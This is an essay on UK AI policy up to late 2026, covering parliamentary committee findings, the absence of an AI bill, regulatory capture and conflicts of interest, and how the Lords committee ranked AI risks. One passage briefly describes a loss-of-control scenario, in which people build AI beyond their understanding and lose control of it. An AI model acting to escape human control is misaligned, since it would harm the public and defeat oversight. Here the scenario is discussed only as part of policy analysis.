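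The legislative programme of May 2026 did not include the promised bill. That autumn, two parliamentary committees complained about the lack of a bill or the gaps that remained without one.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". The committee's MPs and peers found that no single body coordinated AI regulation, more than three years after the White Paper had promised central functions to do this. They also thought that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that used their systems. Webster had raised much the same concern for BT in 2023.

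The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In the same announcement, its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the rules, an arrangement that techUK and the White Paper had rejected. Like techUK, Sobel wanted proportionate regulation, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, but he no longer trusted existing regulators to provide it.

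The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the other complaint in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee praised the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, but pointed out that the institute's work depended on voluntary cooperation. A company did not have to show the institute a new model before release, disclose an incident or act if the institute disagreed with the company's own safety assessment.

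The MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several closely match the Lords committee's 2024 recommendations: there was no statutory power to obtain access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no power to halt a model's deployment and no adequate system of liability. The government had therefore not introduced the mandatory testing, or the powers to enforce it, that the Lords committee had asked for. It had made more progress on expertise, but the institute could still only advise.

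New laws would not close every gap. The MPs noted that companies in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly release models anyone can download, which are hard to control afterwards. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to stop someone abroad from publishing one.

This is one argument for the international route that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took on 30 November 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of his evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee that day. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked how the government would respond to AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham proposed four principles for discussion during the UK's 2027 presidency of the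 G20: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the core principle was that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

The principles on transparency and verification resemble what the Lords committee wanted from mandatory testing, and Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. But the principles do not require companies to let those experts in, and the government still put international agreement ahead of a dedicated British bill. The Lords committee had supported international cooperation in 2024, but said it "must not delay domestic action".

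Some developers may no longer object to firmer rules. Burnham told MPs he had spoken directly to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried about the pace of development and thought "intervention is needed".

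## Regulatory capture and the ranking of AI risks

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was wary of AI companies' advice on regulation, even when the companies were asking for rules. Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve a select group of commercial interests at the public's expense. The committee thought this could happen if companies lobbied for rules that suited them, if officials without technical knowledge came to rely on a narrow pool of private experts, or if everyone involved shared one view and nobody challenged it. Such dependence and groupthink can lead to capture without anyone intending it, and the committee aimed its recommendations at "inadvertent" capture.

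The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", but most of its evidence concerned conditions that could lead to capture rather than actual cases. Witnesses said the public sector had few AI experts and needed closer links with industry, including staff exchanges. In the US, large technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed a rival group, the AI Alliance, which favoured open science. The committee gave no example of a captured British rule, but the UK had hardly any AI rules in early 2024.

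Its main remedy was to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, so that officials would have to consider whether a new rule shut out smaller companies. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked for this, and blamed past inaction for leaving "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Stability AI, which releases open models, would itself benefit from such a policy.

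The committee also wanted officials to measure how new policies affected competition, get more technical training and publish proposed standards for consultation. Outside critics and red teams, whose job is to attack a proposal, would test policies before ministers adopted them. These measures would help against groupthink but do little about lobbying. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025), which covers British lobbying in general, found that the government had gone 27 years without updating its guidance for officials on contact with professional lobbyists.

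### Ian Hogarth and conflicts of interest

The committee cited Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as an example of the problem. In June 2023 the government chose him to lead the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. He and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses connected with his new job. The department said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

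Committee members questioned Hogarth in public and the department's most senior official in private. They praised his commitment to public service and acknowledged that it had cost him money. They said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy.

Their complaint was about disclosure. Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary at Donelan's department, had told Stowell that she and Hogarth had signed a statement setting out the measures. She would not publish it, saying it was commercially sensitive. There was also no deadline for confirming publicly that Hogarth had carried out the measures. The committee recommended that the government outline such measures for senior AI appointments and confirm within six months that they were complete. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Ian Hogarth's declared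 outside interests* (2024) in October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment.

Ministers were reluctant to go much further. In the government's formal response, Donelan said that researchers joining the institute had to declare their conflicts of interest, which the department then managed. Stowell wrote to Donelan in May 2024 that safeguards had to go "beyond declaring interests", because even an unfounded perception of closeness to technology companies could damage public trust. Donelan replied that the government had brought expertise in-house without compromising its impartiality, and pointed out that the institute's team had experience from leading AI companies. Hiring such people makes officials less dependent on outside advice, but it may not prevent groupthink if the hires all come from the same few companies.

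Disclosure has remained uneven. The government's Sovereign AI unit published *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman*, which says Ashman takes no part in decisions that may conflict with her interests. Matt Clifford advised Keir Starmer's government on AI, and Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the department had left some of his AI interests out of his public register. The department said Clifford had declared all relevant interests to it and was selling those that fell within the scope of his duties.

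Clifford later took a job at Anthropic managing its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it related to AI. According to ARIA, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had reviewed the plan and agreed safeguards, but the Commons science committee called it a "clear conflict of interest". According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he gave up the chair within days, saying he did not want the new role to become a distraction. Neither his case nor Hogarth's is evidence that a company obtained a rule it wanted, but both suggest that private safeguards rarely reassure people who can't see them.

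### Strict rules, weak rules and techUK

Capture can make rules too strict or too weak. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz feared they would be too strict, and warned the committee against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative claims about risk. Compulsory safety tests could have this effect, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Andreessen Horowitz had its own interest in light rules for start-ups, but the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had a similar worry.

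Another investor, Nathan Benaich, had given evidence to the inquiry. In an update to Air Street Press's *AI and the Future of Britain*, he read the committee's report as a call to reject the "safety panic" along with regulatory capture. This reading was selective, since the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests.

Companies can also press for weak or delayed rules, leaving the public to bear the harm. The committee's definition of regulatory capture covers this, but its examples mostly concern barriers to competitors. In her April 2024 letter, Donelan cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign that the government's strategy was succeeding. Future rules would bind these companies, so their approval is poor evidence that the rules will protect anyone else.

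The committee did not name techUK in its discussion of capture, and techUK does not look much like a cartel. Most of its members are small firms, and Holden did not ask for licences or compulsory tests that only large companies could afford. It is easier to suspect techUK of favouring weak rules, because Holden thought many regulators already had sufficient powers and wanted research before they received more. But she also asked for better-funded regulators and a central body free of ministers' influence, which a lobby that simply wanted weak regulation would be unlikely to request.

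Dependence on private expertise is a more realistic concern. Holden suggested filling gaps in the central function with secondments and advisory committees, and industry would presumably have supplied many of the people. The committee also favoured secondments, provided they had safeguards and included people from universities and civil society too. techUK has since taken charge of the industry advisory group on AI assurance, where its members may help to shape how others check their products. Publishing draft standards for consultation, as the committee proposed, would be a sensible precaution.

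techUK certainly had access to ministers. In the October transcript of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Holden mentions an event with the Secretary of State that same morning. It had a link to the committee as well, through Lord Kamall's past unpaid work on its Brexit panel. His declared link to the Startup Coalition, another supporter of the White Paper, was current: he sat on its advisory board, also unpaid. But access and old connections are not capture, and the committee went well beyond techUK's position on regulators' powers and safety tests.

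When techUK summarised the committee's report in February 2024, it included the competition objective from the recommendation headed "Guard against regulatory capture" but left out the warning about capture. The summary was short, so the omission may mean little.

### How the committee ranked the risks

The committee's worry about regulatory capture affected how it approached risk. Critics had told it that talk of catastrophe often came from the companies building the models and drew attention away from more immediate problems such as copyright infringement, bias and unreliability. The government's priorities had also changed during 2023. In April it wanted its new taskforce to speed up British AI development and encourage adoption, but by September it had renamed the taskforce to stress risks from the most advanced models. It had also disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits. Dame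 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought ministers had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. The committee recognised that some organisations had an interest in exaggerating risks and others in playing them down. Its witnesses also did not divide as the critics might have expected. Phil Blunsom of Cohere, which develops LLMs, saw no strong existential risk from them, while the academic Stuart Russell was much more worried.

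For security risks, the committee borrowed a scale from the government's 2023 National Risk Register:

| Level | Economic loss (pounds) | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

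The committee expected the most immediate harms over the next three years to be cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation, all at a minor to moderate level. It thought LLMs would make these existing activities easier and cheaper without creating new kinds of danger. Lyric Jain, who runs a counter-disinformation firm, estimated that the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000.

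Small improvements in cyberattacks can still be expensive for the victims. The committee recalled that the WannaCry attack of 2017, long before ChatGPT, affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million.

The scale suits some of these harms poorly because it counts only deaths, casualties and money. The committee's worst case for disinformation was a national election whose result people continued to dispute long afterwards. Its worst case for abuse imagery was so much material that the police could no longer respond. We can learn little from the rating "moderate" about how serious either would be. The committee treated bias and discrimination separately and did not put them on the scale.

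It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out. The possible causes included a biological or chemical attack, far more destructive cyber tools, and the sudden failure of a model connected to water, gas or electricity supplies.

The committee still wanted the government to prepare, because nobody knew what the warning signs would be. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that scientists understood the warning signs for pandemics but had not worked them out for AI catastrophes. Ministers might therefore miss a growing danger, and if it came from an open model, they could not recall the copies. Russell added that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which LLM developers could not do.

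The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an "immediate priority", an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. The call for mandatory safety tests rested on the same reasoning. In the April response, Donelan said officials were running a risk register that covered catastrophic and immediate risks, but she did not directly answer the request for warning signs.

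### What Holden said about risk

Holden's concerns were mostly near-term. When asked about further challenges, she raised deepfakes and misinformation, which had come up repeatedly at techUK's round table that morning. She thought "further measures" were probably necessary before the general election, but did not say what they should be. This was one of the few points on which she suggested doing more without first asking for a review.

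Lord Griffiths recalled a physicist he had known who worked on the Manhattan Project and later founded the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. He asked whether people at the cutting edge of AI had enough room to raise concerns. Holden wanted clear lines of escalation inside companies, regulators and the central function, so that staff could report worrying developments quickly. She thought these would be particularly important for new cyber risks.

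This was a useful suggestion, since a developer's own staff may be the first to see the warning signs that McLean could not yet describe. But a line of escalation works only if the person who receives the warning is willing to act, and Holden did not discuss protection for staff whose managers ignored them. Her other proposals, global standards and a central review of which risks were new, could have covered catastrophes too, but she did not mention catastrophic or existential risk.

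### The forecasts in late 2026

The three-year forecasts run until February 2027. Bean and colleagues had warned the committee that attempts to predict the pace of AI research would probably fail, although they themselves expected fairly steady progress.

The committee's forecast on cyberattacks has held up well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

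The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This fits the committee's view that an attacker would still need expertise and facilities. However, the committee was also worried about hostile states and sophisticated terrorist groups, and the trial tested only novices. The models also dated from mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel.

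No AI-related event in the UK is known to have come near the catastrophic threshold. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, since an event with a one-in-five chance usually doesn't happen.

### Was concern about existential risk exaggerated?

The committee defined existential risk as a global threat to human life, and in its summary it called concern about this risk "exaggerated". It was more cautious in the chapter on risk, where it said such a threat was almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

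The committee had good reasons for its view in 2024. No existing system could pose such a threat, and the scenario depended on several disputed steps, in which people would build AI far beyond their understanding, put it in charge of important systems and then lose control of it. Russell himself thought LLMs were only "a piece of the puzzle" because they could not make and carry out long-term plans. Children and fraud victims were already suffering from the misuse of AI, and ministers could not give everything equal attention. Even in November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any task it set them.

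The best argument against the committee starts from its own estimate that an existential threat was "highly likely" not to arise within a decade. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the committee meant the same, which it did not say, it left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such a threat. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the chance elsewhere as "remote". But even a 1 per cent chance would justify a great deal of concern, given that the committee compared the possible outcomes to nuclear war and to a pandemic that killed over 7 billion people.

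AI's ability to work on long tasks has also improved faster than many people expected. In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported. The committee had cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a forecast, and greater ability does not by itself make AI uncontrollable.

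By 2025, ministers had become less dismissive. Peter Kyle, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, told Parliament that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from misuse, and that nobody yet knew their full extent. The committee had good reasons to put cyberattacks and abuse imagery first in 2024, but it could have done so without calling the longer-term concern exaggerated.
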